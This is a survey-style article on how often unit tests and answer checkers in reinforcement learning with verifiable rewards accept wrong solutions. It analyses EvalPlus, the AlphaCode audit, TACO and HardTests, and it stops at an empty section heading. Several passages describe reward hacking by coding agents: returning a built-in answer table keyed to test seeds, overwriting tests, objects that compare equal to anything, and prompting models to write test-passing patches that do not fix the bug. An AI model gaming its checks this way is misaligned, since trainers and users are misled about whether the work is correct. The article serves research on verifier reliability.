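# How often unit tests and answer checkers reward wrong solutions, and what reinforcement learning does with the errors

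## What counts as a false positive, and why published rates differ

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose solutions a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program accepts or rejects it, and the training algorithm makes solutions like the accepted ones more likely. Most tasks are mathematics problems with a known final answer or programming problems with unit tests, which run the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi trace the name to the training recipe of Tülu 3, an open language model, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

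Reinforcement learning with unit tests or answer checkers is inexpensive because nobody has to grade the solutions. But with no other check, a wrong solution that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Published rates for this error range from a few per cent to well over half. Some of that spread reflects real differences between datasets, but much of it comes from papers using different denominators.

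### From verdict to training signal

Researchers call the checking program the verifier and the model in training the policy. At each step the policy samples a group of solutions, or rollouts, to the same task, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Many training runs then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

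$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

If the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted programs is wrong, it still gets +1.73, because the formula treats both the same. If the wrong program is the only one accepted, its advantage rises to about +2.65. Rare successes get the largest advantages, which is desirable on a hard task unless the accepted program is wrong. When the verifier accepts all eight rollouts, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

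Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong solutions. This does not necessarily increase the ratio of wrong solutions to correct ones, because GRPO reinforces the correct ones equally and there may be many more of them.

### Two kinds of verifier

For code, the verifier is a test suite. It runs the program on a list of inputs, compares each output with the expected one, usually as plain text, and gives the reward only if every test passes. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes passing as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, because a failed test is evidence of a fault, but a program can pass every test and still have faults that the tests don't expose.

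*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fault that tests easily miss. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node up to the root separately, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. A test suite built only from randomly generated trees would reward this program, because those trees are shallow and it finishes quickly. On a tree that is one long chain, the depth equals the number of nodes, and the program exceeds the time limit.

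For mathematics, the verifier is an answer checker. It extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it (by stripping spaces and formatting, for instance), and compares it with a reference answer using text rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Each step can go wrong. A checker that compares text may reject a correct answer, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists faults that make checkers accept wrong answers, including a tolerance loose enough to admit a nearby wrong value and taking the first number anywhere in the response as the answer. A checker with the latter fault would give full reward to a response that mentions 12 first and concludes 15, if the correct answer is 12.

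### Wrong according to whom

A false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct solution that it rejects. In training, a false positive rewards a mistake, while a false negative penalizes correct work.

Both definitions require knowing which solutions are correct, and the verifier cannot settle that. Researchers use a stricter check as a stand-in: a larger test suite, the verdict of the competition website that set the problem, a comparison with a reference fix, or a person reading the code. To test answer checkers without a separate judge, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites the reference answer to change its meaning and submits the result, so any acceptance is certain to be an error.

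The false positive rate can change by a factor of about nine depending on what is used as a stand-in for correctness. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 patches that a coding agent had written for software bugs. Other researchers had used the agent's accepted work to fine-tune a model. All the patches had passed their tests, and none was identical to the reference fix. 60.7% of them behaved differently from that fix on at least one input, but only 19.4% did so on an input that the bug report described. A language model reviewed those cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. It classed the other cases as unclear or as harmless differences, such as in ordering or formatting. Two further model reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of the cases, so even the lowest figure depends on models' judgement.

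Larger test suites also have errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) audited 2,821 programs that had earned reward in training but then failed an extended suite, and could confirm only about 48% of them as wrong. Papers also differ on whether to count correct programs that are too slow. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reported an error rate of 4% for the test suites of CodeContests, a set of competition problems, when counting only incorrect programs, and 46% when also counting correct programs that were too slow.

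### Three denominators

Even with full agreement on which solutions are wrong, "false-positive rate" has at least three meanings in the literature.

In statistics, the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of all wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Ray uses the term this way. *CodeContests+* (2025) and *AetherCode* (2025) report the complement, the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the tests reject. A true negative rate of 90% is an FPR of 10%.

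Other authors divide by the number of accepted solutions, which gives the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* calls this a false positive rate. He et al. report its complement, the share that are correct, as precision. Zhang's "FP mass" is the same kind of fraction, but it counts a solution as wrong if it fails the extended suite.

The two can be far apart. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are correct and 800 wrong, and the verifier accepts all the correct ones and 80 of the wrong ones. The FPR is 80 out of 800, or 10%. The verifier has accepted 280 solutions, though, and 80 of those are wrong, which is 28.6%. Now give the same verifier a better policy:

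| | 200 of 1,000 correct | 800 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 80 | 20 |
| All solutions accepted | 280 | 820 |
| FPR | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong share of accepted solutions | 28.6% | 2.4% |

The verifier has not changed, and the wrong share has fallen by a factor of twelve. In general, if $c$ is the share of solutions that are correct, $t$ the share of correct solutions accepted and $f$ the FPR, then

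$$\text{wrong share of accepted solutions} = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + tc}$$

So the wrong share depends on the policy as much as on the verifier. It is high for weak models and hard problems. Converting it into an FPR requires knowing how many wrong solutions the verifier rejected.

If the policy improves during training and the FPR stays fixed, the wrong share must fall, so a flat wrong share means the FPR has risen. To keep the wrong share at 28.6% while the number of correct solutions rises from 200 to 500, the verifier would have to accept 200 of the remaining 500 wrong ones, an FPR of 40%. A higher FPR need not mean the policy has learned to exploit the verifier, since the easy mistakes may have disappeared first and left the subtle ones.

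Ray ran math-verify, an open-source answer checker, on 100 responses. It accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones, so its FPR was 16.7% (10 of 60) and its wrong share was 20% (10 of the 50 it accepted). All ten wrong responses it accepted mentioned the right value in prose without stating it as the final answer, so they count as wrong only under Ray's stricter rule. Neither rate estimates how often the checker errs on ordinary model output, because Ray wrote the responses to provoke errors.

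Any FPR depends on which wrong solutions go into the denominator. Almost any test suite will reject programs that crash on the first input, so including many of them lowers the rate. *CodeContests+* sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. This allows a fair comparison between two test suites on the same submissions, but a policy in training may make different mistakes. *AetherCode* reports that its tests reject every incorrect solution in its collection. This is a strong result, but the tests could still accept wrong programs outside that collection.

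The wrong share also depends on how solutions are picked for inspection. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* gives 60% for APPS, an older set of programming problems, which He and colleagues restate as 60% of the programs that pass being wrong. The figure comes from 50 problems that a model had "solved" within 10,000 attempts each, with a person inspecting one accepted program per problem. If only one of the 10,000 attempts at a problem passed, and it was wrong, the wrong share for that problem would be 100% and the FPR would be 0.01%. Counting every accepted program instead would give more weight to problems that the model solves easily, and would probably produce a lower figure.

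The last of the three rates, the task-level acceptance rate, is the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one known wrong solution. It depends on how many wrong solutions were tried and how good they were. If each wrong attempt at a task had an independent 10% chance of passing, one attempt would expose a gap in the tests 10% of the time, and twenty attempts would expose one 88% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some test suites have no gap to find, but trying more solutions can't lower the rate.

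Rajan's audit asked language models to write patches that pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, without fixing the bug. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same tests, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs, and 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) accepted such a patch in at least one run. Rajan concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. It is a poor guide to how much wrong code a policy will submit when it isn't asked to. By contrast, the 6.9% above, from a different set of tasks, is the share of wrong patches from an agent that was trying to fix the bugs.

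### Honest mistakes and exploits

A false positive can be an ordinary mistake or an exploit. In an ordinary mistake, the program attempts the task but contains a bug that no test exposes. Zhang studied false positives of this kind and describes them as wrong solutions that "read as honest attempts". An exploit targets the grader. It may return stored answers for the known test inputs, overwrite the tests, or define an object that compares equal to anything.

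Rajan found both among the wrong fixes in the coding agent's accepted work. One patch made a component load only 400 of the 589 items it should have loaded, which looks like an incomplete repair. Another, which earned the same reward from the tests, checked for the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a built-in table.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats exploitation, which it calls reward hacking, as a special case of false positives. Ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests, while reward hacking comes from an agent that actively looks for shortcuts. The paper's examples include an agent that finds the original fix on the internet and submits it. This stretches the term, because a copied fix can be correct, and then the verifier is right to accept the code even though the trainers didn't want the agent to get it that way. Copying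 a correct fix is a problem for training, but it does not belong in a count of wrong solutions accepted.

Attempts at exploitation do not always succeed, either. In the Qwen Team's coding runs, 60% of all rollouts passed, compared with 72% of those in which the agent retrieved a solution from elsewhere and 47% of those in which it tampered with the tests. These are correlations, and agents may tamper with tests mainly on tasks they cannot solve.

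The distinction matters in training because a missed edge case usually earns reward on only one task, while a trick against the grader may work on every task that shares the grader. Training can then reward the same behaviour repeatedly.

The literature is divided on whether training amplifies false positives. Rad, Filom and colleagues argue in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that training eliminates wrong solutions as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of correct solutions than of wrong ones (a positive Youden index), so its errors mainly slow training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) that when acceptance depends on a feature the policy can learn to produce (a trigger), false positives can multiply from a low starting rate until true performance stalls or collapses.

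## Short programming exercises: what EvalPlus found when it added tests

Both sides of this dispute start from the wrong solutions that the tests accept before training begins. HumanEval and MBPP are good for counting these solutions because both are sets of short Python exercises that came with few tests and now have a much larger suite to check the original one against.

HumanEval, from OpenAI, has 164 hand-written tasks. The model gets the first line of a function and a docstring (a short description of what the function should do) and completes the code, which then has to pass a hidden test suite. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), from Google, has 974 tasks written by crowd workers, each with a brief description and three tests. HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per task, but four tasks with over a hundred randomly generated checks raise that average. Without those checks, it is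 7.3.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus to find out how many programs pass only because there are so few tests. Their extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, about 80 times as many as HumanEval. The later MBPP+ has about 35 times as many tests as MBPP. Zhang counts 105.4 tests per task in MBPP+ and 3.1 in MBPP.

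### How EvalPlus generates tests

EvalPlus gets the correct output for each test by running a reference solution, so the work lies in finding inputs that expose mistakes.

ChatGPT writes the seed inputs. Its prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction, such as a request for corner cases. Three prompts yield about 30 seeds per task. A language model is useful because some tasks need inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which random generation rarely produces. ChatGPT supplies only the inputs, so it doesn't have to produce the correct outputs.

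Asking ChatGPT for hundreds of inputs per task would be slow and expensive, so a simple program makes the rest by slightly changing the seeds in ways that suit their data type. Liu and colleagues call this type-aware mutation. The program raises or lowers a number by 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats, inserts or alters an item in a list. From the list [6, 8, 1] it might make [6, 8], [6, 8, 1, 1] or [7, 8, 1]. Each valid new input can then be changed in turn. Liu and colleagues aimed for 1,000 additional inputs per task within an hour.

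Some of these inputs are invalid for the task. If a function expects a positive number, the task does not define what it should do with −1, so two correct programs may return different things. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts, which are assertions such as n > 0, for 83 of the 164 tasks. EvalPlus discards any input that violates them.

EvalPlus then runs the candidate program and the reference on every remaining input and compares the outputs, which is called differential testing. The outputs must match exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ slightly. On each test the candidate may take up to four times as long as the reference, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer, so HumanEval+ also rejects programs that give the right answer too slowly, such as a naive recursion for a Fibonacci-like sequence.

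Running hundreds of tests takes time, so EvalPlus can also select a small subset that is nearly as effective. The subset must execute every branch of the code that the full suite executes, catch every artificial bug that the full suite catches, and reject every wrong program by other models that the full suite rejects. An artificial bug is a small change made to the reference solution, such as replacing "<" with "≤". A greedy algorithm picks tests until all three conditions hold. The resulting suite, HumanEval+-mini, has 16.1 tests per task.

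### A wrong program that passes the original tests

Task 58 of HumanEval asks for the sorted unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT wrote a short program that finds the common elements and sorts them correctly. Its last line, `return list(set(common_elems))`, then turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list. That step is a mistake, because a Python set does not preserve order. Liu and colleagues show what happens on the original inputs and on an added one:

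| Input lists | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] (original) | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] (original) | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] (added) | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The added lists expose the error because their common elements include 8. In the standard version of Python, a small set has eight slots and stores a whole number in the slot given by its remainder on division by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen to come out in ascending order, while 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, say the wrong solution passed the original tests because the inputs were too short, but the added lists are no longer than the original ones.

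This is an ordinary mistake and not an exploit, but training on the original tests would reward it in full.

### What happened to the scores

The usual score on these benchmarks is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers sample n programs per task, count the number c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

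The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n include none that pass. If 2 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 for that task is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78. Because c counts every program that the tests accept, including wrong ones, weak tests inflate the score. Papers often describe c as the number of correct programs.

Liu and colleagues scored 26 models on both suites. They drew 200 programs per task at each of four levels of randomness. They also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so produces one fixed program per task. To save cost, they used only greedy decoding for GPT-4. With random sampling, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%, pass@10 by up to 24.9% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. These are relative falls, so a drop from 50% to 40% would count as 20%. The pass rate fell on 156 of the 164 tasks.

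Some rankings changed too. With greedy decoding on the original tests, ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama both scored 73.2%, ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama led with 67.1%, followed by WizardCoder-CodeLlama with 64.6% and ChatGPT with 63.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that weak tests can put models in the wrong order. That seems right in principle, but this reversal is weak evidence for it, because WizardCoder-CodeLlama's lead over ChatGPT on HumanEval+ is only two tasks, and the three models rank in the same order on both suites when pass@1 is measured with random sampling.

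These scores are from 2023, and the models are long out of date. The gap between scores on the two suites is still informative because it measures the tests as well as the models.

### From a fall in pass@k to an error rate

A fall in pass@k is not a false-positive rate. The FPR divides by the number of wrong programs, and pass@k doesn't count those. Greedy scores make the conversion easy, because there is one program per task and the percentages translate into whole programs. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on HumanEval, which is 145 of 164 programs, and 76.2% on HumanEval+, which is 125. If HumanEval+ is right about all of them, the original tests accepted 20 wrong programs. The same calculation for three other models from the table by Liu and colleagues gives:

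| | GPT-4 | Phind-CodeLlama 34B | Code Llama 34B | InCoder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted by the original tests | 145 | 117 | 85 | 26 |
| Of these, rejected by HumanEval+ | 20 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| All wrong programs, of 164 | 39 | 54 | 94 | 144 |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 13.8% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| FPR | 51% | 13% | 16% | 4% |

So GPT-4's score fell by 12.2 percentage points, 13.8% of its accepted programs were wrong, and the original tests accepted 51% of its wrong programs. (The running text of the paper gives GPT-4's relative fall as 13.1%, which does not quite match its own table.)

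The same tests caught 96% of InCoder's wrong programs but only about half of GPT-4's, probably because few of GPT-4's programs were wrong and many of those failures were subtle. The FPR of an improving policy may rise for the same reason, though this evidence compares different models rather than following one model through training. Phind-CodeLlama had both a low share of wrong programs and a low FPR, which shows that two models with similar scores can differ a good deal in how careful their code is.

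The relative fall in pass@k equals the share of accepted programs that were wrong only when each task has one program. At higher k the two differ. Suppose 100 of 200 programs for a task pass the original tests and 50 of those are wrong. Pass@1 halves, from 0.5 to 0.25, but pass@100 stays at almost exactly 1, because any draw of 100 programs is nearly certain to include a correct one. If only one of the 200 passes, and it is wrong, pass@100 drops from 0.5 to zero. The 28.9% figure therefore mostly reflects tasks on which the few programs that passed were wrong, and is a poor measure of the share of all accepted programs that were wrong.

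Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used many more programs per task, at least 200 on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. The errors were concentrated in certain tasks. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs failed the extended tests.

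Lozhkov and colleagues published greedy MBPP scores on both suites when they introduced the StarCoder2 models. DeepSeekCoder-33B, the best model in their comparison, fell from 73.2% to 59.1%, so 19% of its programs accepted by the original tests were wrong. Across all 13 models, this share ranges from 14% to 20% on MBPP and from 8% to 24% on HumanEval.

### Errors in the references and in the added tests

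These shares assume that the extended tests are right. In differential testing, a faulty reference solution makes the tests reject correct programs and accept wrong ones that share its fault. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the HumanEval reference solutions, compared them with the originals, and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11% of tasks. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

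One of the ten is meant to check whether a date is valid, but its rule for months with 30 days is missing a pair of brackets. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the reference solution rejects the 31st of every month, including valid dates such as 12-31-1999. None of the original tests included an input that would reveal the error.

There have been more problems with MBPP. *MHPP* (2024) traced 18.8% of the model errors it examined on MBPP to the tasks themselves: 10.6% to unclear descriptions and 8.2% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. In April 2024 the maintainers of EvalPlus cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 because some tests inherited from MBPP were wrong. They expected this, together with a better output check, to raise scores by about four percentage points. Two months later they corrected the reference solutions of three more tasks.

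It can be hard to tell whether a test is wrong. Lozhkov and colleagues discuss an MBPP task that asks whether all dictionaries in a list are empty. They call one test wrong because it expects "true" for a list that contains {1, 2}. But they also argue that a solution should ignore items that aren't dictionaries, which would make the test correct, because {1, 2} is a set in Python.

Stroebl and colleagues still found problems in the 378 remaining tasks. On 28 of them, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers. They excluded these 28 tasks and another 29 on which some programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones, for a total of 57 tasks, or 15%.

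The 28 tasks make up 7.4% of MBPP+ and could alone distort an error rate considerably. If models pass the original tests on them about as often as on other tasks, a bug in the checker would make roughly 7% of all accepted programs look like false positives. That is a third to a half of the 14% to 20% of accepted programs counted as wrong. The estimate is rough, and the StarCoder2 scores come from the older edition with 399 tasks, but it is consistent with Zhang's audit, which could confirm only about 48% of the apparent false positives.

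HumanEval+ and MBPP+ can also err in the other direction, by accepting programs that are wrong. Liu and colleagues present their suites as more rigorous tests and not as proofs, and name formal verification as future work. Their own experiment on reducing the suite gives an idea of how much depends on which tests happen to be there. For each model, they selected tests without using that model's own failures. Converted into programs, the results for GPT-4 are:

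| Tests kept, in addition to the originals | Tests per task | Wrong GPT-4 programs caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to execute every branch of the code | 11.3 | 4 |
| Enough to catch every artificial bug | 11.4 | 9 |
| Enough to reject other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 16 |
| All of the above | 16.1 | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 20 |

Tests that ran every branch missed 16 of the 20 wrong programs, so code coverage is a poor measure of whether a test suite can be trusted. Tests chosen to catch other models' mistakes did much better but still missed four. A policy in training may also make mistakes that no earlier model has made, and there is no larger suite to check how many of those HumanEval+ would accept.

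People can also find wrong solutions by reading the code, though they probably miss many. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) collected 557 wrong HumanEval solutions by six models, including 19 that had passed the tests and were found to be wrong by manual inspection. That is an FPR of 3.4%, at the bottom of the range in the table of four models above. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but bugs like the misplaced set conversion are easy to overlook when reading code.

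### How researchers use the extended suites now

Researchers still use HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as quick checks of whether code works, often in experiments on other subjects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used greedy pass@1 on HumanEval+ to measure how a prompt's wording affects code. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used MBPP+ to evaluate a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own outputs with feedback from teacher models. The paper describes MBPP+ as having about five times as many tests as MBPP, far below Zhang's count.

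In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise their solutions to 164 HumanEval tasks and 378 MBPP tasks over nine further turns without changing what the code does. The share of programs that passed fell by 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano and by 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had to drop requests such as giving a function a more descriptive name, because the test program calls each function by a fixed name and would have rejected correct code.

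Researchers, including Stroebl and colleagues, have also used the extended suites to evaluate the original ones. Zhang used them in training as well, rewarding some models for passing MBPP's original tests and others for passing the added ones.

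## Competition problems: error rates in APPS, CodeContests and TACO

HumanEval and MBPP together have just over 1,100 tasks, and researchers mostly use them to evaluate models. Training requires many more problems, and a large share of these come from programming competitions. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced APPS, which has 10,000 problems. CodeContests, released with DeepMind's program-writing system AlphaCode, has about 13,600, and the dataset in *TACO* (2023) has 26,443. Several newer training sets reuse these problems but replace the tests.

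The tests need replacing because competition websites often keep the originals private. A contestant submits a program to the website's judge, a server that runs it on hidden tests under time and memory limits and returns a verdict. Codeforces, one of the largest of these websites, displays tests after a contest but cuts off any longer than about 400 characters. Outsiders can therefore copy only the small tests, and the missing ones include large inputs, such as a list of 100,000 numbers, that expose slow programs.

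According to *CodeContests+*, the APPS tests come from crawling websites, CodeContests adds altered copies of existing tests, and TACO uses inputs written by a language model. TACO's training problems have 51.6 tests each on average, but Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis* (2026), found about 4,000 problems with five tests or fewer in TACO-verified, a version of TACO used for training. APPS has 131,777 tests in total. The half set aside for evaluation averages 21.2 per problem, which leaves only about five per problem for the half meant for training.

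### The AlphaCode audit

The best-known error rates for APPS and CodeContests come from the small audit in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, in which the researchers read one accepted program by a 1-billion-parameter model for each of 50 problems per dataset. They sorted the programs into wrong, correct but too slow, and correct. The paper gives percentages, which translate into these counts:

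| | APPS | HumanEval | CodeContests, original tests | CodeContests, with added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests per problem | 21.0 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 203.7 |
| Attempts per problem | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong, of 50 | 30 | 15 | 31 | 2 |
| Correct but too slow, of 50 | 5 | not counted | 13 | 21 |
| Correct and fast enough, of 50 | 15 | 35 | 6 | 27 |

The HumanEval column is a useful check on the method. Its rate of 30% is higher than the 6% to 24% from the extended tests with greedy decoding, probably because the audit gives full weight to problems on which only a few of 200 attempts passed.

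The researchers made the added tests by changing existing inputs at random, much as EvalPlus later did. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. The fall from 31 wrong programs to 2 therefore reflects both better tests and the removal of badly tested problems.

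Two wrong programs out of 50 is compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 14%. The estimate also applies to the validation problems, which researchers use to evaluate models. The training problems have about 96 tests each instead of 204, and the researchers did not drop the badly tested ones, so the error rate there is probably higher than 4%. The error rate in the training half of APPS, which has about five tests per problem, is probably also higher than in the audited problems, which had about 21.

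The added tests did little to catch slow programs. Random changes of this kind leave an input at roughly its original length, so short inputs stay short, and a program that is too slow for 100,000 numbers may handle 20 instantly. The number of slow programs in the sample rose from 13 to 21, presumably because they replaced wrong programs that the new tests had removed.

He and colleagues cite the audit's 46% for CodeContests as the share of accepted programs that are correct but too slow. The 46% also includes the 4% that are wrong, so the correct figure is slightly lower, at 42%.

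Whether a slow program counts as wrong matters little on HumanEval but a great deal on competition problems. For many of these problems, the obvious method is easy to write but a fast one is hard to find. A competition judge rejects the obvious method for exceeding the time limit, but a test suite with only small inputs accepts it, so a policy can earn full reward without learning the skill the problem was meant to test.

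### TACO's tests on difficult problems

On 1,253 problems from Codeforces and the Japanese website AtCoder, He and colleagues compared the tests in TACO and CodeContests with those in their own dataset, HardTests. Three language models each wrote ten programs per problem. Like the judges, the researchers counted slow programs as wrong.

In the worst case they report for TACO, 90.2% of the programs that passed its tests were wrong or too slow. This figure is for one fairly weak model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on Codeforces problems in the upper four of seven difficulty levels. On the easiest level, with both websites combined, 3.6% of the same model's accepted programs were wrong.

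The 90.2% may be too high because of how the researchers sampled programs. Codeforces does not release its full tests, so they submitted programs to the website to get verdicts. They submitted 5% of the programs that got the same result from all three datasets and 50% of the rest. A program that passes all three test suites is likely to be correct, so submitting fewer of those raises the share of wrong programs. The researchers mention no correction for this.

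The AtCoder results don't have this weakness, because AtCoder used to publish its tests and the researchers could run every program on an archived copy. He and colleagues report only percentages, but these are precise enough to work out the likely counts. For the most difficult AtCoder problems they are:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs written | 15 | 46 | 300 |
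| Programs accepted by TACO's tests | 50 | 79 | 338 |
| Of these, wrong or too slow | 37 | 44 | 122 |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 74% | 56% | 36% |

The wrong share of accepted programs falls by half from the weakest model to the strongest, but only because the stronger models write many more correct programs. TACO's tests accepted more than three times as many wrong programs from GPT-4o as from the 7B model. Each model wrote the same number of programs, and GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong ones, so its FPR must be more than three times as high. HumanEval showed the same pattern, where weak tests caught nearly all of a weak model's mistakes and about half of GPT-4's.

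CodeContests did somewhat worse than TACO in this comparison. On the Codeforces problems, 55% of the 7B model's accepted programs and 15% of GPT-4o's were wrong or too slow, averaged over the difficulty levels. The 46% from the AlphaCode audit lies between these two rates.

TACO's tests also rejected 84 of GPT-4o's 300 correct programs. One cause is that TACO compares outputs as plain text even when a problem has more than one acceptable answer. He et al. give the example of an AtCoder problem that requires dividing one number by another and allows an error of 0.001. A program that prints the right answer with ten decimal places fails TACO's tests if the reference answer has a different number of digits.

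### How HardTests generates its inputs

HardTests covers 26,600 problems. He et al. used GPT-4o to write the material for the tests, at a cost of about $0.23 per problem. They generated four kinds of input, each designed to make up for a weakness in the others.

The simplest are ten small inputs that the model writes directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement. A model cannot usefully write out a list of 100,000 numbers, so for large inputs it writes a short program that generates random inputs within the allowed range, and the researchers run that program 20 times.

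If a problem's answer is "yes" or "no" and nearly all random inputs give "no", a program that always prints "no" would pass a random test. For such problems the model writes a separate generator for each possible type of answer, and each generator produces ten inputs.

The last kind, which He and colleagues call hacking inputs, is meant to catch wrong programs that pass all the other tests. The model first describes several flawed solutions, such as checking every possibility by brute force or overlooking a special case. It then works out when each would fail and writes a generator for inputs of that kind. Its instructions give the example of a problem that asks whether a whole number is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers "yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2, so 2 should be added as a test input.

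An AtCoder problem shows why large random inputs are not enough to catch slow programs. The task is to find the largest number of moves a player can make along a row of up to 100,000 squares, starting from any square and moving right as long as the next square is no higher than the current one. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B wrote a program that tries every starting square and counts the moves from each. When the heights are random, each walk ends after a step or two and the program finishes quickly. When the heights fall steadily from left to right, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program needs about 5 billion steps for 100,000 squares. The program passed TACO's tests and the random inputs but timed out on a hacking input with steadily falling heights.

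Before using an input, HardTests runs a validator, also written by GPT-4o, to check that the input obeys the rules in the problem statement. The correct outputs come from up to eight solutions written by people. To protect against faulty solutions, the researchers require two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. They had to give up on 6.6% of the 32,500 problems because every supposedly correct solution was wrong. About a quarter of the problems in the finished dataset also have a custom program for comparing outputs, for cases such as lists whose order doesn't matter.

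The AtCoder results for GPT-4o show what each kind of input contributes on the most difficult problems:

| Tests | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 122 | 216 |
| HardTests, small inputs only | 313 | 299 |
| With random inputs, or inputs for each type of answer | 76 | 297 |
| With hacking inputs as well | 54 | 294 |

Most of the improvement comes from the large generated inputs. Hacking inputs remove another 22 wrong programs, but also three correct ones. Even so, 54 of the 348 programs (15.5%) that pass the complete HardTests suite are wrong. For the 7B model, 10 of the 24 passing programs (42%) are wrong.

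All of this requires correct solutions to supply the outputs, and problems invented by a language model usually come without any. For those problems, He and colleagues had a model write a slow brute-force solution, which is easier to get right, and used it to compute the answers for small inputs. They also added one input of maximum size, which a program passes if it finishes in time, whatever it prints. On 165 AtCoder problems, this method had an FPR of 17.7%, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder, in which a model writes the inputs and outputs together.

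For TACO-verified, Ye and colleagues also had a language model write input generators and validators. Their tests detected 93% of a set of wrong programs, an FPR of 7%. However, they had models of different sizes write those wrong programs for the purpose, and such mistakes may be easier to catch than those a policy makes when trying to solve the problem.

### CodeContests+ and the tests that reject everything

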